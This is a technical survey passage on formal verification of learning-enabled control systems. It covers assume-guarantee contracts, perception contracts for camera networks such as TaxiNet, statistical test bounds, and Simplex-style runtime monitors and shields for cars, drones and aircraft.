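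One remedy for proofs of progress is to state deadlines. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), on the verification of computer networks, includes time in the assumptions. In the copying example, "c is 1 by step 5" could rest on "d is 1 by step 4", and so on back to the start, where both are 0, so the proof correctly fails. Developers could in principle avoid circular rules altogether. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that several circular rules cannot prove some true properties, and gives a complete rule whose proofs can be converted efficiently into non-circular ones.

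### Computing contracts automatically

Tools such as OCRA and AGREE check whether an engineer's contracts fit together. Pacti, built by Incer, Badithela and colleagues, computes the contract of the combined system or of a missing part. It first supported linear inequalities like those in the sensor example. It does not compose contracts whose assumptions depend on each other in a circle.

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extended Pacti to conditions over time. These can cover the start, every step, or events that must keep recurring, so they include some forms of progress. In the paper's main example, a supervisor chooses a car's speed from the distance to an obstacle, and the vehicle follows the command to within 0.5 metres per second. When no warning is active, the supervisor may command a speed in metres per second as low as a tenth of the distance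 in metres, such as 1.7 metres per second at 17 metres. The vehicle's contract assumes a command of at least 2 metres per second whenever the car is supposed to be moving. Pacti found the mismatch and added an assumption that neither contract contained, that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away whenever no warning is active. This won't hold in traffic, so an engineer would have to change one of the contracts.

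Narter and colleagues also computed a quotient. The target required the vehicle's speed, in metres per second, never to exceed the distance minus 1. They used Pacti to derive that the supervisor's command must not exceed the distance minus 1.5, which leaves room for the vehicle's tracking error. We worked out this kind of margin by hand in the previous section. The compositions and the quotient together took about a second to compute.

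Computing time rises steeply with the number of internal variables. On one family of problems with true-or-false variables, the computation took 0.06 seconds with two internal variables, 27 seconds with six, and more than ten minutes with eight. Pacti's results are also conservative approximations. On nontrivial random test problems, the method for deriving assumptions was exact in 35 per cent of cases, and the method for deriving guarantees in 79 per cent. An inexact assumption is stricter than necessary, so Pacti may reject components that would work.

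Contracts can also make invariants easier to find. An invariant for a large system is complicated because every step of every component must preserve it. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give each component a contract and search for a local invariant that only this component's steps must preserve. Together, the local invariants form an invariant of the whole system. With some human help, this worked for a protocol in use at the database company MongoDB that no existing automatic method could handle. The system contained no neural network. A network without memory has no state for an invariant to describe, so one would only have to prove that its outputs meet the guarantee in its contract.

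### Establishing the network's guarantee

The distance sensor's contract states that the error never exceeds 2 metres when visibility is at least 100 metres. The contract separates this claim from all others but provides no evidence for it. Developers can try to prove the claim, test it or check it while the car drives.

A proof that the network meets its contract supports the strongest conclusion about the system, for example that the car never hits the wall on a journey of any length, as long as visibility stays above 100 metres. Network verifiers can provide such proofs for networks with a handful of inputs. For a camera, however, nobody can write down which pictures correspond to which distance (the next section covers contracts for cameras).

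Sometimes a good design makes the proof about the network unnecessary. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) study an emergency brake that uses the median of the distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow. If these two readings are accurate, the median is too, whatever the camera's network outputs, because the median is either one of the two readings or lies between them. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Both guarantees applied in 35 per cent of the simulated scenes.

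In the remaining 65 per cent, Vin and colleagues relied on testing, which supports only a statement about probability. If n independent test drives all go well, then with confidence c the true share of good drives is at least

(1 − c)^(1/n).

For 1,000 drives and 99.9 per cent confidence, the bound is 99.3 per cent. If the distance sensor passes such a test and the controller has a proof, at least 99.3 per cent of drives in similar conditions are collision-free. If the controller has only passed its own test, the bounds p₁ and p₂ combine to p₁ + p₂ − 1, or 98.6 per cent. With ten tested components, the bound falls to 93.1 per cent. The confidence levels multiply if the tests are independent.

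After eight hours of simulation, Vin and colleagues could guarantee with 99.8 per cent confidence that the brake keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of scenes. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, the same amount of testing gave 91.55 per cent, which testing with the guarantees passed within 15 minutes. One percentage point of the brake's shortfall comes from an assumption that the brakes work 99 per cent of the time. For a drone that flies along a wall, the bounds were 99.81 per cent with the guarantees and 99.61 per cent without them. These results show that contracts make testing more efficient, but they are little evidence about real networks, because the simulated camera reported the true distance plus random noise.

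According to Vin and colleagues, any change to a system invalidates earlier tests of the whole, but with contracts only the changed component needs new tests. This is right if the contracts are proved. But a contract that has only been tested depends on the situations that occurred in the tests, and the other components affect which situations occur. For example, a new controller that drives closer to the wall may expose the sensor to distances that were rare in the earlier tests.

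The third option is to check the contract while the car drives. A separate instrument can measure visibility. The guarantee is harder to check because it refers to the true distance, which the car doesn't know. If a laser's error is guaranteed to be at most 0.5 metres, the car can accept the sensor's reading whenever the two readings differ by at most 1.5 metres, since the sensor's error is then at most 2 metres. With such a laser, the car may not need the sensor, which is a common problem with checking guarantees at run time. When the check fails, a fallback controller has to take over, so the claim becomes that at every step either the guarantee holds or the fallback is in charge. Retraining the network can't invalidate this claim, though it may leave the car on the fallback most of the time. The proof now depends on the laser, the check and the fallback instead. As *AI Alignment as a Systems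 Problem* (2026) points out, checking a step locally does not establish that the specification is legitimate or that its assumptions about the environment are true.

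## Can a camera-based component be given a contract?

Engineers can write a contract for a camera and the network behind it if the contract doesn't mention pixels, since nobody can write down exactly which images show a runway line or an obstacle. The controller receives only a few numbers, such as a distance, rather than the image itself, and safety depends on how far these numbers are from the true values.

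*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) gives an example from lane keeping. A network called LaneNet detects lane markings in colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, so each image consists of 393,216 values. The software reduces these values to the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the angle between the car and the lane. A contract can limit the errors in these two numbers.

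### Conformance and correctness

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a *perception contract* as a function M that assigns a set of acceptable estimates M(x) to every true state x. It has to meet two conditions:

1. Conformance: in every state x, and in all the weather and lighting that the contract covers, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
2. Correctness: the system stays safe if the controller receives any estimates at all from these sets.

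Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder to prove. For example, the braking controller from the previous section is safe as long as the reading is below 2p + 3, where p is the true distance to the wall. M(p) can therefore contain all readings below that bound. A reading of 42 is acceptable at 20 metres, but at 1 metre the reading must be below 5.

The correctness proof doesn't involve the network, but conformance is a claim about a real camera in real weather, so developers have to measure it. They record images together with the true distance, measured with a more precise instrument, and count how often the estimate lies in the set.

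### How wrong may TaxiNet be?

Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between them from a picture of the taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) worked out what the rest of the system needs from TaxiNet. They divided the distance into left, middle and right, and the angle into left, straight and right, which gives nine possible estimates. They modelled the controller and the aircraft as a finite system in which the network may return any of the nine at any time. An algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states and rules out the estimates that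 lead to them, leaving the weakest assumption about the network that keeps the system safe.

If the aircraft is on the right side of the taxiway and pointing right, only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left if the estimate is "right side, pointing right", "right side, straight" or "middle, pointing right", so two wrong estimates are as safe as the correct one. If the aircraft is on the right side but parallel to the line, it can safely turn left or go straight, so six of the nine estimates are safe. Boeing uses such conditions on the estimates to help find requirements for the network.

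The computation took less than a tenth of a second with nine estimates and 82 seconds with 303, when the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states. The network isn't part of the model, so its size doesn't affect the computation, and the result doesn't establish that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove this formally and suggest checking the assumption at run time instead.

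A run-time check can't use the aircraft's true position, so they also computed an assumption about the sequence of estimates alone. For the nine-estimate model, this assumption has seven states, one for each combination of position and angle that the modelled aircraft can safely reach. This is possible because the starting point and the controller's commands determine where the aircraft is in the model, as in dead reckoning. On a real taxiway, a crosswind could push the aircraft away from the calculated position, and the check would then compare the estimates with the wrong state.

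The check also stops the system whenever an estimate violates the assumption. For both versions of TaxiNet that the researchers analysed, the probability of such a stop approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

A network that breaks its contract now and then may still be good enough, and a probability can express this. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its errors. For the aircraft's angle, they found:

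| True angle | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for the distance, with five classes. The estimate was correct for only 62 per cent of the images, but most of the errors were mild. Of the 7,024 images from the left or right of the line, the network placed only eight on the wrong side.

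These tables replace the camera and the network in the model. When the modelled aircraft points straight ahead, the model draws "left" with probability 0.304, "straight" with 0.675 and "right" with 0.021. The system becomes a *Markov chain*, in which the current state determines the probability of each next state. The program PRISM can compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second.

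The error rates are estimated from a limited number of images, so the researchers also computed confidence intervals for the final probability. This was much harder, and they could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

The method assumes, as the paper states, that the test images are representative of those the aircraft will encounter and that their distribution doesn't change over time. The chain also draws a fresh error at every step, so consecutive errors are connected only through the aircraft's position and angle. The model therefore doesn't represent a wet surface that causes the network to make errors for a whole minute.

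### Learning a bound from data

Li and colleagues fit their contracts to data. For each state x, one function predicts the network's typical estimate, and another gives a radius around it that should contain a chosen share of the estimates. If a share p̂ of n independent samples lies within the radius, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For a gap of one percentage point and δ = 0.1 per cent, n has to be about 34,500.

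The method was tested on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, with varying brightness and sun angle. If a proof of safety fails, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions in which the network performs badly, and learns a tighter contract for the rest. After 12 rounds it had found a set of conditions for which the proof succeeded. Some of the removed conditions were surprising. At normal brightness, glare from the sun at certain angles hid the runway features that the network detects, but in dimmer light sun at the same angles helped.

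The contract contained 92.4 per cent of 40,000 sampled estimates, but the safety theorem requires it to contain all of them. In 30 simulated landings under the permitted conditions, about 410 of 30,000 estimates lay outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. Unless these estimates were concentrated in a few landings, the theorem applied to hardly any of the landings. All 30 landings were safe, although one left the region computed in the proof. By the formula for test drives in the previous section, 30 successes support only the claim that at least 90.5 per cent of landings are safe, at 95 per cent confidence.

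The contract was a better guide to which conditions are dangerous. Under the lighting conditions that the algorithm had excluded, 8 of 10 landings failed. In a second study, a drone flew through gates in fog and poor light. The contract contained 72.4 per cent of the estimates, but all 20 flights under permitted conditions succeeded, and 19 of the 20 flights under other conditions failed.

A perception contract gives the possible estimates for a known state, but a car on the road knows the estimate and needs the state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore invert the contract:

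M⁻¹(y) = {x | y ∈ M(x)}.

If readings are off by at most 2 metres, a reading of 10 means the wall is between 8 and 12 metres away, and a careful controller acts as if it were 8. Miao and colleagues trained a second network to estimate this range and passed the riskiest state in it to the controller. They tested this on a simulated camera-based cruise control, in 45 scenarios where the original system had become unsafe. The correction made 33 of them safe and lengthened the journeys by 2.8 per cent on average. The other 12 probably stayed unsafe because the learned range did not contain the true state, so the second network also needs evidence of conformance.

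### Trains that watch the track

The B method, which was used to develop the software for the Paris metro, has also been applied to trains with learned perception. In 2023, a group at the University of Düsseldorf published a formal B model of train control with AI-based obstacle detection. In 2024, the group combined such models with shields and *certified control*. Vu's doctoral thesis from the same group, *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (2025), describes a simulator that connects a real AI component to a B model. The AI component chooses the actions, the B model determines which are safe, and repeated random runs are used to estimate how often something goes wrong.

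In certified control, the learned component must supply evidence for its output, and a separate, much simpler program checks it. For a railway signal, the checker might confirm that the shape and colours in the marked part of the image fit the signal the network reported. The proof about the train's control can then rely on the checker instead of the network.

How much this helps depends on whether the network must supply evidence of obstacles or evidence that the track is clear. A checker that examines reported obstacles can reject false alarms, but it can't catch a fallen tree that the network overlooks, because there is no report to check. To catch such errors, the checker would need evidence from the network that the track is clear, such as laser measurements of the ground along the whole braking distance. The train would then brake whenever this evidence was missing.

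### Proofs for some scenes and tests for the rest

ScenicProver, the tool by Vin and colleagues from the previous section, attaches a probability to a contract. Developers write a program that generates possible scenes at random. The tool then reports a lower bound p on the probability that a random run satisfies the contract, along with a confidence c. The result is sound if the bound is correct in at least a fraction c of such analyses.

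Suppose one contract covers a share q of the scenes and holds with probability at least p₁, and another covers the rest with probability at least p₂. ScenicProver's *weak merge* combines them into a contract for all scenes, which holds with probability at least

q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂.

If the first contract has a proof, p₁ is 1, and only the other scenes need testing.

In the drone study, the advantage over testing the whole system comes entirely from scenes that were not simulated. The drone estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors, and must stay more than 1 metre from a wall and the floor. Vin and colleagues assume that both estimates are accurate to 0.3 metres when reception is good and the wind is moderate, as in 53 per cent of scenes. Under this assumption, they proved the drone safe in those scenes. In eight hours the tool simulated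 1,738 of the other scenes without a failure and counted 1,980 scenes covered by the proof as successes without simulating them, for a total of 3,718. Testing the whole system for eight hours gave 1,752 successes. At 99.9 per cent confidence, these totals yield the bounds of 99.81 and 99.61 per cent. The improvement disappears if the assumption about the sensors is wrong.

The comparison for the emergency brake is less direct. Vin and colleagues present the lower figure, 91.55 per cent, as the result of testing the whole system. But according to the tool's output, both analyses tested whether the measured distance stayed within 0.1 metres of the true distance, and both relied on a proof for the controller and an assumption about the brakes. A run counted as a failure if the measured distance was off by 0.2 metres, even if the car stopped in time. A test that counted only how often the car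 came too close might have given a higher bound than either analysis.

### Three misses in a row

Systems often combine several images so that one error does no harm. Suppose a detector misses a person on the track in 1 per cent of test images, and the train fails to brake only after three misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million.

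Three consecutive images, however, show the same person in the same clothes and the same light. Let q be the miss rate in a particular scene, and suppose that misses are independent once the scene is fixed. The probability of three misses in a row is then the average of q³ over all scenes, which can be far larger than the cube of the average:

| Miss rate in different scenes | Average miss rate | Three misses in a row |
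|---|---|---|
| 1% in every scene | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 50% in one scene out of 100, about 0.5% in the others | 1% | 1 in 800 |
| 100% in one scene out of 100, 0% in the others | 1% | 1 in 100 |

In the second row, the first miss still has a probability of 1 per cent. But a miss makes it much more likely that the scene is difficult, so the probability of a second miss is 25 per cent, and of a third about 50 per cent. The average of q³ is never below the cube of the average of q, so one in a million is the best case for three misses in a row.

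The average error rate is the same in all three rows, so counting errors in single images can't distinguish between them. The developers have to test sequences. To show with 95 per cent confidence that three misses in a row are rarer than one in a million, they would need about three million independent sequences with no such run.

TaxiNet's errors do cluster. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided its test images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the angle correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. They then built a separate Markov chain for each kind of lighting and computed the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line in 40 steps, if it starts on the line and straight at least 90 per cent of the time:

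| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| all images pooled | all images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled chain behaves as if someone switched the light on or off at random before every picture. Its result is ten times too high for an aircraft in bright light and far too low for one in the dark.

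Safeguards can also depend on independence. The 2023 study of error rates added a check that rejects suspicious images and makes the camera try again, up to a fixed number of times. The check rejected 17.9 per cent of the test images. In the model, each attempt is independent, so three rejections in a row have a probability of about 0.6 per cent. But if low sun caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next two. The drone in ScenicProver's study takes the median of its two position readings and the previous result, which limits the harm from one bad reading but not from a long series of them. The simulation by Vin and colleagues partly allows for this by choosing the quality of the satellite reception once per flight, but the individual measurement errors are still independent from step to step.

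### Scenes unlike those in the tests

A statistical guarantee applies to the average over the scenes from which the developers sampled, not to any particular scene. It may no longer hold if the mix of scenes changes.

If no kind of scene becomes more than k times as common as it was in the tests, the probability of failure grows at most k-fold. Based on the tests, the drone's failure rate is at most 0.19 per cent, so if difficult weather became ten times as common, the limit would be 1.9 per cent. If 5 per cent of flights took place in conditions that never occurred in the tests, such as snow, the drone might fail on every one of them. The lower bound on its success rate would then fall from 99.81 to 94.8 per cent, and there would be no bound for the flights in snow alone.

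Watson and colleagues can handle changes between conditions that they have sampled. Suppose that a stretch of taxiway in any of these conditions leads to failure with probability at most ε, provided that the aircraft's likely positions at the start meet a certain requirement, and that they meet it again at the end if the aircraft hasn't failed. Then k stretches, in any order, lead to failure with probability at most

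1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε = 5 per cent and ten stretches, this is 40 per cent. The order of bright and dark no longer matters, but an expert still has to list the conditions in advance and supply representative images for each.

Li and colleagues name changes in the distribution of scenes as an open problem for perception contracts, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a perception component should be able to output "unknown", so that the controller can slow down or stop. It is difficult to recognise when the component should do this. The check on TaxiNet's images was one attempt. Among the images it accepted, the share of correct angles rose from 70 to 76 per cent, so almost a quarter were still wrong. The check uses rules about neuron values that accompany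 known errors, and nothing ensures that a new kind of scene would trigger them.

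## Can a monitor make safety independent of the network?

A car can't easily check its camera's distance estimate without the true distance. If the distance is known, a monitor can easily check whether a proposed action is safe. For the car that picks a velocity, the monitor only has to test whether p + Tv > 0 each time the network proposes one.

Let g be any network. The car uses g(p) if p + T × g(p) > 0, and otherwise stands still. Both choices satisfy the guard of *move*, the first because the monitor checked it and the second because p > 0 is the invariant. The network and monitor together therefore refine the envelope whatever g computes. In the hybrid program from the section on VerSAILLE, v := ∗ replaces the network, and only the monitor and the fallback in the controller need a proof.

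This was easy because the car could stop at once. A real car needs room to brake, so its monitor has to step in well before the danger is visible in the current state.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual design for such a system is the *Simplex architecture*, which combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple fallback controller verified by proof, and a switch that chooses between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first wanted it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to replace control software while a system was running, and later used it with neural networks.

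Lui Sha, who developed the idea, explains it with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. In his example, a developer has verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. The fast program may rearrange the items but can't add, change or delete any. When it finishes, a short verified routine checks that the list is in order. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

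A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody can say in general which command is right. But the switch only has to predict whether the fallback could still take over safely after the command. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the first controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the second can handle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that the fallback need not do the same job as the main controller. For example, a fallback for a taxi may simply pull over.

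### When does the fallback have to take over?

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a point it must not pass, and its fallback controller brakes at 4 m/s². Stopping from speed v at braking rate b takes a distance of v²/(2b), which is 50 metres here. The switch decides once a second, and each decision takes effect a second later. In the meantime, the network may accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s².

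If the switch leaves the network in control now, the network could therefore accelerate for two seconds before the fallback gets its turn. The car would cover 44 metres, reach 24 m/s and need another 72 metres to stop. So the network may keep control only if at least 116 metres are left. In general, with a for the greatest acceleration and τ for the length of two cycles, the distance D must satisfy

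D ≥ vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

The worst case from exactly 116 metres looks like this:

| Time | Speed | Distance left | Needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 116 m | 50 m | keep the network |
| 1 s | 22 m/s | 95 m | 60.5 m | switch |
| 2 s | 24 m/s | 72 m | 72 m | fallback brakes |

The switch acts at one second, while the car still seems to have plenty of room, because keeping the network in control would require 132.5 metres at that speed. The car then stops exactly at the spot.

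### A car that pulls over

Kobayashi and colleagues modelled such a switch in Event-B for a car that has to change lanes and stop at a marked spot on the shoulder. They divided the manoeuvre into stages and built three machines for the last stage, in which the car is already in the shoulder lane.

The first machine, described in the first section, models the controller as a whole. Its single event must keep the car short of the spot, within the speed limit and with enough room to brake.

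The second machine adds the two controllers and the switch. A new variable records which controller is driving, and the single event becomes four: control stays with the network, passes from the network to the fallback, stays with the fallback, or passes from the fallback to the network. The new invariant is that whenever the network is driving, the car could accelerate as hard as possible for one more cycle and still have room to brake. At 20 m/s, with the numbers above, this requires at least 81.5 metres. Guard strengthening for the network's events follows from this invariant, because whatever the network does in one cycle, the car still has the room that the first machine requires.

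The remaining task is to prove that each step preserves the new invariant, and Kobayashi and colleagues found the switching condition by attempting this proof. Suppose the switch checked only one cycle ahead and left the network in control with 81.5 metres remaining. After a second of full acceleration, the car would be travelling at 22 m/s with 60.5 metres left, just enough to stop if it braked immediately. But the network would still be in control for the next second, and the invariant requires room for that second too. The car would reach 24 m/s with 37.5 metres left, but would need 72 metres to stop. The proof therefore fails with this condition but succeeds if the switch checks two cycles ahead.

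In the third machine, the fallback cruises at constant speed for D/v − v/(2b) seconds and then brakes for v/b seconds. If it takes over at 20 m/s with 90 metres left, it cruises for 2 seconds, covering 40 metres, and brakes for 5 seconds, covering the other 50. In the second machine, the fallback's events contained requirements on the next position and speed. The third machine replaces these with the actual motion, and guard strengthening now means proving that this motion meets the requirements.

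Rodin, the software for Event-B, generated the proof obligations, but Kobayashi and colleagues had to prove every one by hand. The model needs real numbers, which Event-B supports only through an extension that Rodin's automatic provers handle badly. They don't report how many obligations there were.

In this model, the network may do anything the event guards allow, but the guards limit acceleration to a known maximum and keep the speed below the legal limit. An Event-B guard prevents an event from happening, but engineers would have to build a limiter to stop the network from speeding in a real car. The acceleration limit matters too, because on a downhill road where the car can gain 3 m/s every second, the switch would need 130.5 metres, not 116.

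The safety proof also depends on how other vehicles behave. In the lane-changing stage, the car must keep a distance from the car ahead equal to its own braking distance minus the other car's emergency braking distance. If both drive at 20 m/s, and the car needs 50 metres to stop while the car ahead, braking at 8 m/s², needs 25, the required distance is 25 metres. The formula comes from *responsibility-sensitive safety*, a set of rules for proving that a car avoids collisions as long as others also follow certain rules. The formula allows for sudden braking ahead, but the Event-B model assumes that all other cars keep a constant speed. The proof relies on this assumption to show that the gap can't shrink, since the fallback never accelerates and the car ahead never slows down. It doesn't establish that the switch works while the car ahead is braking.

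The same approach could save work if the general argument for Simplex didn't have to be repeated in every model. *Formal Verification of Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) adds proof rules for this purpose to a logic for driving scenarios.

### What enforcement requires

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, prove a theorem of this kind for robots in general. SOTER is a programming language in which a developer supplies an advanced controller, a fallback and a safety requirement, and the compiler generates the switch. Let S be a set of safe states, S⁺ a smaller set inside it, and Δ the time between two decisions. The theorem requires that:

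1. both controllers and the switch run at least once in every period Δ;
2. from any state in S, the fallback keeps the system in S forever;
3. from any state in S⁺, the system stays in S for 2Δ whatever the advanced controller does.

The switch removes the advanced controller if some sequence of actions could take the system out of S within 2Δ, and brings it back when the state is in S⁺. The system then never leaves S. The proof uses only the set of actions the advanced controller could output, and no other fact about that controller.

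Condition 2 is usually the hardest to meet. S has to be a set of positions and speeds from which the fallback works, like the states in which a car has room to brake. Defining S as "not touching an obstacle" isn't enough, because no fallback can save a drone flying fast towards a wall a centimetre away. Such a set is easy to find for a car, because a parked car is usually safe. A plane can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback must be able to fly and land it.

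The switch also needs the system's state as an input. The pull-over model assumes that the car's exact position is available, and Kobayashi and colleagues suggest adding a margin for sensor errors. If the position could be off by 2 metres, the threshold of 116 metres would become 118. But if the position comes from a camera and a second network, safety still depends on that network, and all the difficulties in the previous section apply again. A second copy of the same software is little help, because both copies may fail on the same picture. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends backups that use different algorithms or different sensors.

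The check and the fallback also have to run on time. Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a simulated surveillance drone that flew about 1,500 kilometres in 104 hours. A fallback took over and averted a likely failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the switch had made the right decision, but the computer didn't run the fallback soon enough. The theorem didn't cover these crashes, because its first condition had failed. The simulations ran on an ordinary operating system, and they believe that a real-time system, which guarantees when each program runs, would have prevented the crashes. Sha lists timeliness among the things to verify, and adds that faults in the unverified software must not be able to corrupt the fallback or the switch.

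Finally, the requirement must be one that the monitor can enforce by stepping in. Safety properties are good candidates, because each violation happens at a definite step and a monitor can act before it. If the requirement is that the car eventually arrives, there is no last moment at which the monitor must act. A deadline would create one, but a fallback that parks the car would miss the deadline. A monitor that looks at one run at a time can't enforce secrecy, since the delivery van in the first section reveals its cargo only through the difference between two runs. Some safety properties are also beyond the controller's power to guarantee, since no choice of speed ensures that nobody ever drives into the back of the car.

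Batteries meet the conditions well, and SOTER's drone has a separate switch for them. A state is safe if the battery has some charge left. The fallback lands the drone when the charge drops below the amount needed to land from the greatest height plus the most that any sequence of actions could use in 2Δ. If landing takes at most 10 per cent and the worst actions use 2 per cent, the threshold is 12 per cent. Two other switches protect the route planner and the low-level flight control. The guarantees of all three combine because no two switches control the same outputs. Desai and colleagues leave open what to do when one switch's guarantee holds only if another one switches too.

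### Shields

A Simplex switch hands over control for a while, whereas a *shield* works on single actions, either restricting the policy to safe ones or replacing an unsafe choice. A computer can build a shield by treating control as a game. In each turn, the controller picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the states that the action could lead to. The controller wins if the system stays safe forever.

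Suppose a car is approaching a wall at s metres per step. Before each step, the controller can lower s by one, keep it or raise it by one. At speed 4, the car can at best slow to 3, so it crashes in the next step if the wall is 3 metres away or less. The algorithm first marks such states as lost. In each later round, it also marks every state from which all actions lead to a crash or to a lost state. At speed 4, the second round adds distances of 4 and 5 metres, and the third adds 6 metres. From 7 metres, the car can travel 3, 2 and 1 metres and stop a metre short of the wall, so the algorithm marks no more states at this speed. When a round adds no states at any speed, the unmarked states are the *winning region*.

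The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the car in this region. At speed 4, the car must slow down if it is 7 to 10 metres away. From 11 metres it may also hold its speed, and from 16 metres it may also speed up. If the environment could also affect the outcome, for example because the wheels might slip and carry the car a metre further, an action would have to keep the car in the region for every possible outcome.

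This is a control envelope computed by an algorithm rather than a person, and any policy that acts through the shield refines it. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, call such a shield *maximally permissive*. It forbids an action only if allowing that action would make safety impossible to guarantee, so no correct shield for the same game interferes less. It may still forbid actions that would have turned out well, because the game assumes that the environment behaves in the worst possible way.

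The algorithm has to go through every state, so the model must be finite and fairly small. Cano and colleagues study requirements on speed, acceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, in models where a state is only a position. The shield then has to store earlier positions. They prove that one stored position is enough for a speed limit, two for an acceleration limit and three for a jerk limit, and that in general no shield can work with fewer. On a road with 100 positions, the stored positions have 100, 10,000 and a million possible combinations, respectively. Their faster method checks the speed limit first and discards everything that breaks it, so it never examines the acceleration of a car that is already too fast.

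Some shields avoid the search by using a trained network, a certificate of the kind described earlier, to classify actions as safe or unsafe. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that such a shield provides no guarantee unless the certificate has been verified, and proposes verifying it while the system runs.

### What intervention costs

In one of the drone experiments, the advanced controller was part of a standard autopilot, not a neural network. Alone, it took 10 seconds to fly a set course but could hit obstacles. The fallback alone took 24 seconds, and the two with a switch took 14. So safety cost 4 seconds, and using the autopilot wherever possible saved 10. In the long simulation the advanced controllers were in charge more than 96 per cent of the time. (A later section reports what monitors cost on a highway-driving task.)

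Developers can reduce how much the monitor restricts the network in several ways. The simplest is to check more often. If the car from the pull-over example made a decision every tenth of a second instead of every second, the network could keep control down to about 56 metres instead of 116, only 6 metres more than the braking distance. This requires a check and a fallback that reliably finish within a tenth of a second.

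A monitor can also look at what the network actually proposes instead of assuming the worst. If the monitor can veto an action before it takes effect, a car at 20 m/s needs the following room for one second of each action:

| Proposed action | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 81.5 m |
| Hold speed | 70 m |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 50 m |

The monitor will then never override a network that brakes sensibly as it nears the spot. With the once-a-second switch, the monitor would take control at 116 metres even if the network was about to brake.

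Giving control back to the network also helps. Desai and colleagues criticise earlier systems for defining only the switch to the fallback. In SOTER, the developer can require the fallback to always bring the system into S⁺ in finite time and keep it there for at least Δ. The theorem doesn't need this condition to guarantee safety, but without it the robot might stay on the fallback permanently. The pull-over model allows a return to the network in principle, under the same two-cycle condition. But once the fallback has begun to cruise, the distance shrinks while the speed stays the same, so the condition gets harder to meet. The network can regain control only if it slowed the vehicle during its last second in control.

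Another approach is to keep the network away from the boundary. In an extension called *Neural Simplex*, the safe controller passes some information to the advanced controller, which reduces unnecessary switches.

### From the model to machine code

The switch and the fallback are programs too, and an error in either would undo the guarantee. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) carried a safety proof from a dL model down to the machine code on a small wheeled robot.

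In their model, the robot drives along a corridor towards an obstacle at distance d. Its top speed is V, and it makes a new decision after at most ε seconds. If d ≥ εV, it may choose any speed up to V; otherwise it must stop. With V = 25 cm/s and ε = 0.22 seconds, εV is 5.5 cm. The model represents the untrusted controller as an arbitrary choice of speed, which ModelPlex turns into a monitor as described earlier. The fallback is to set the speed to zero.

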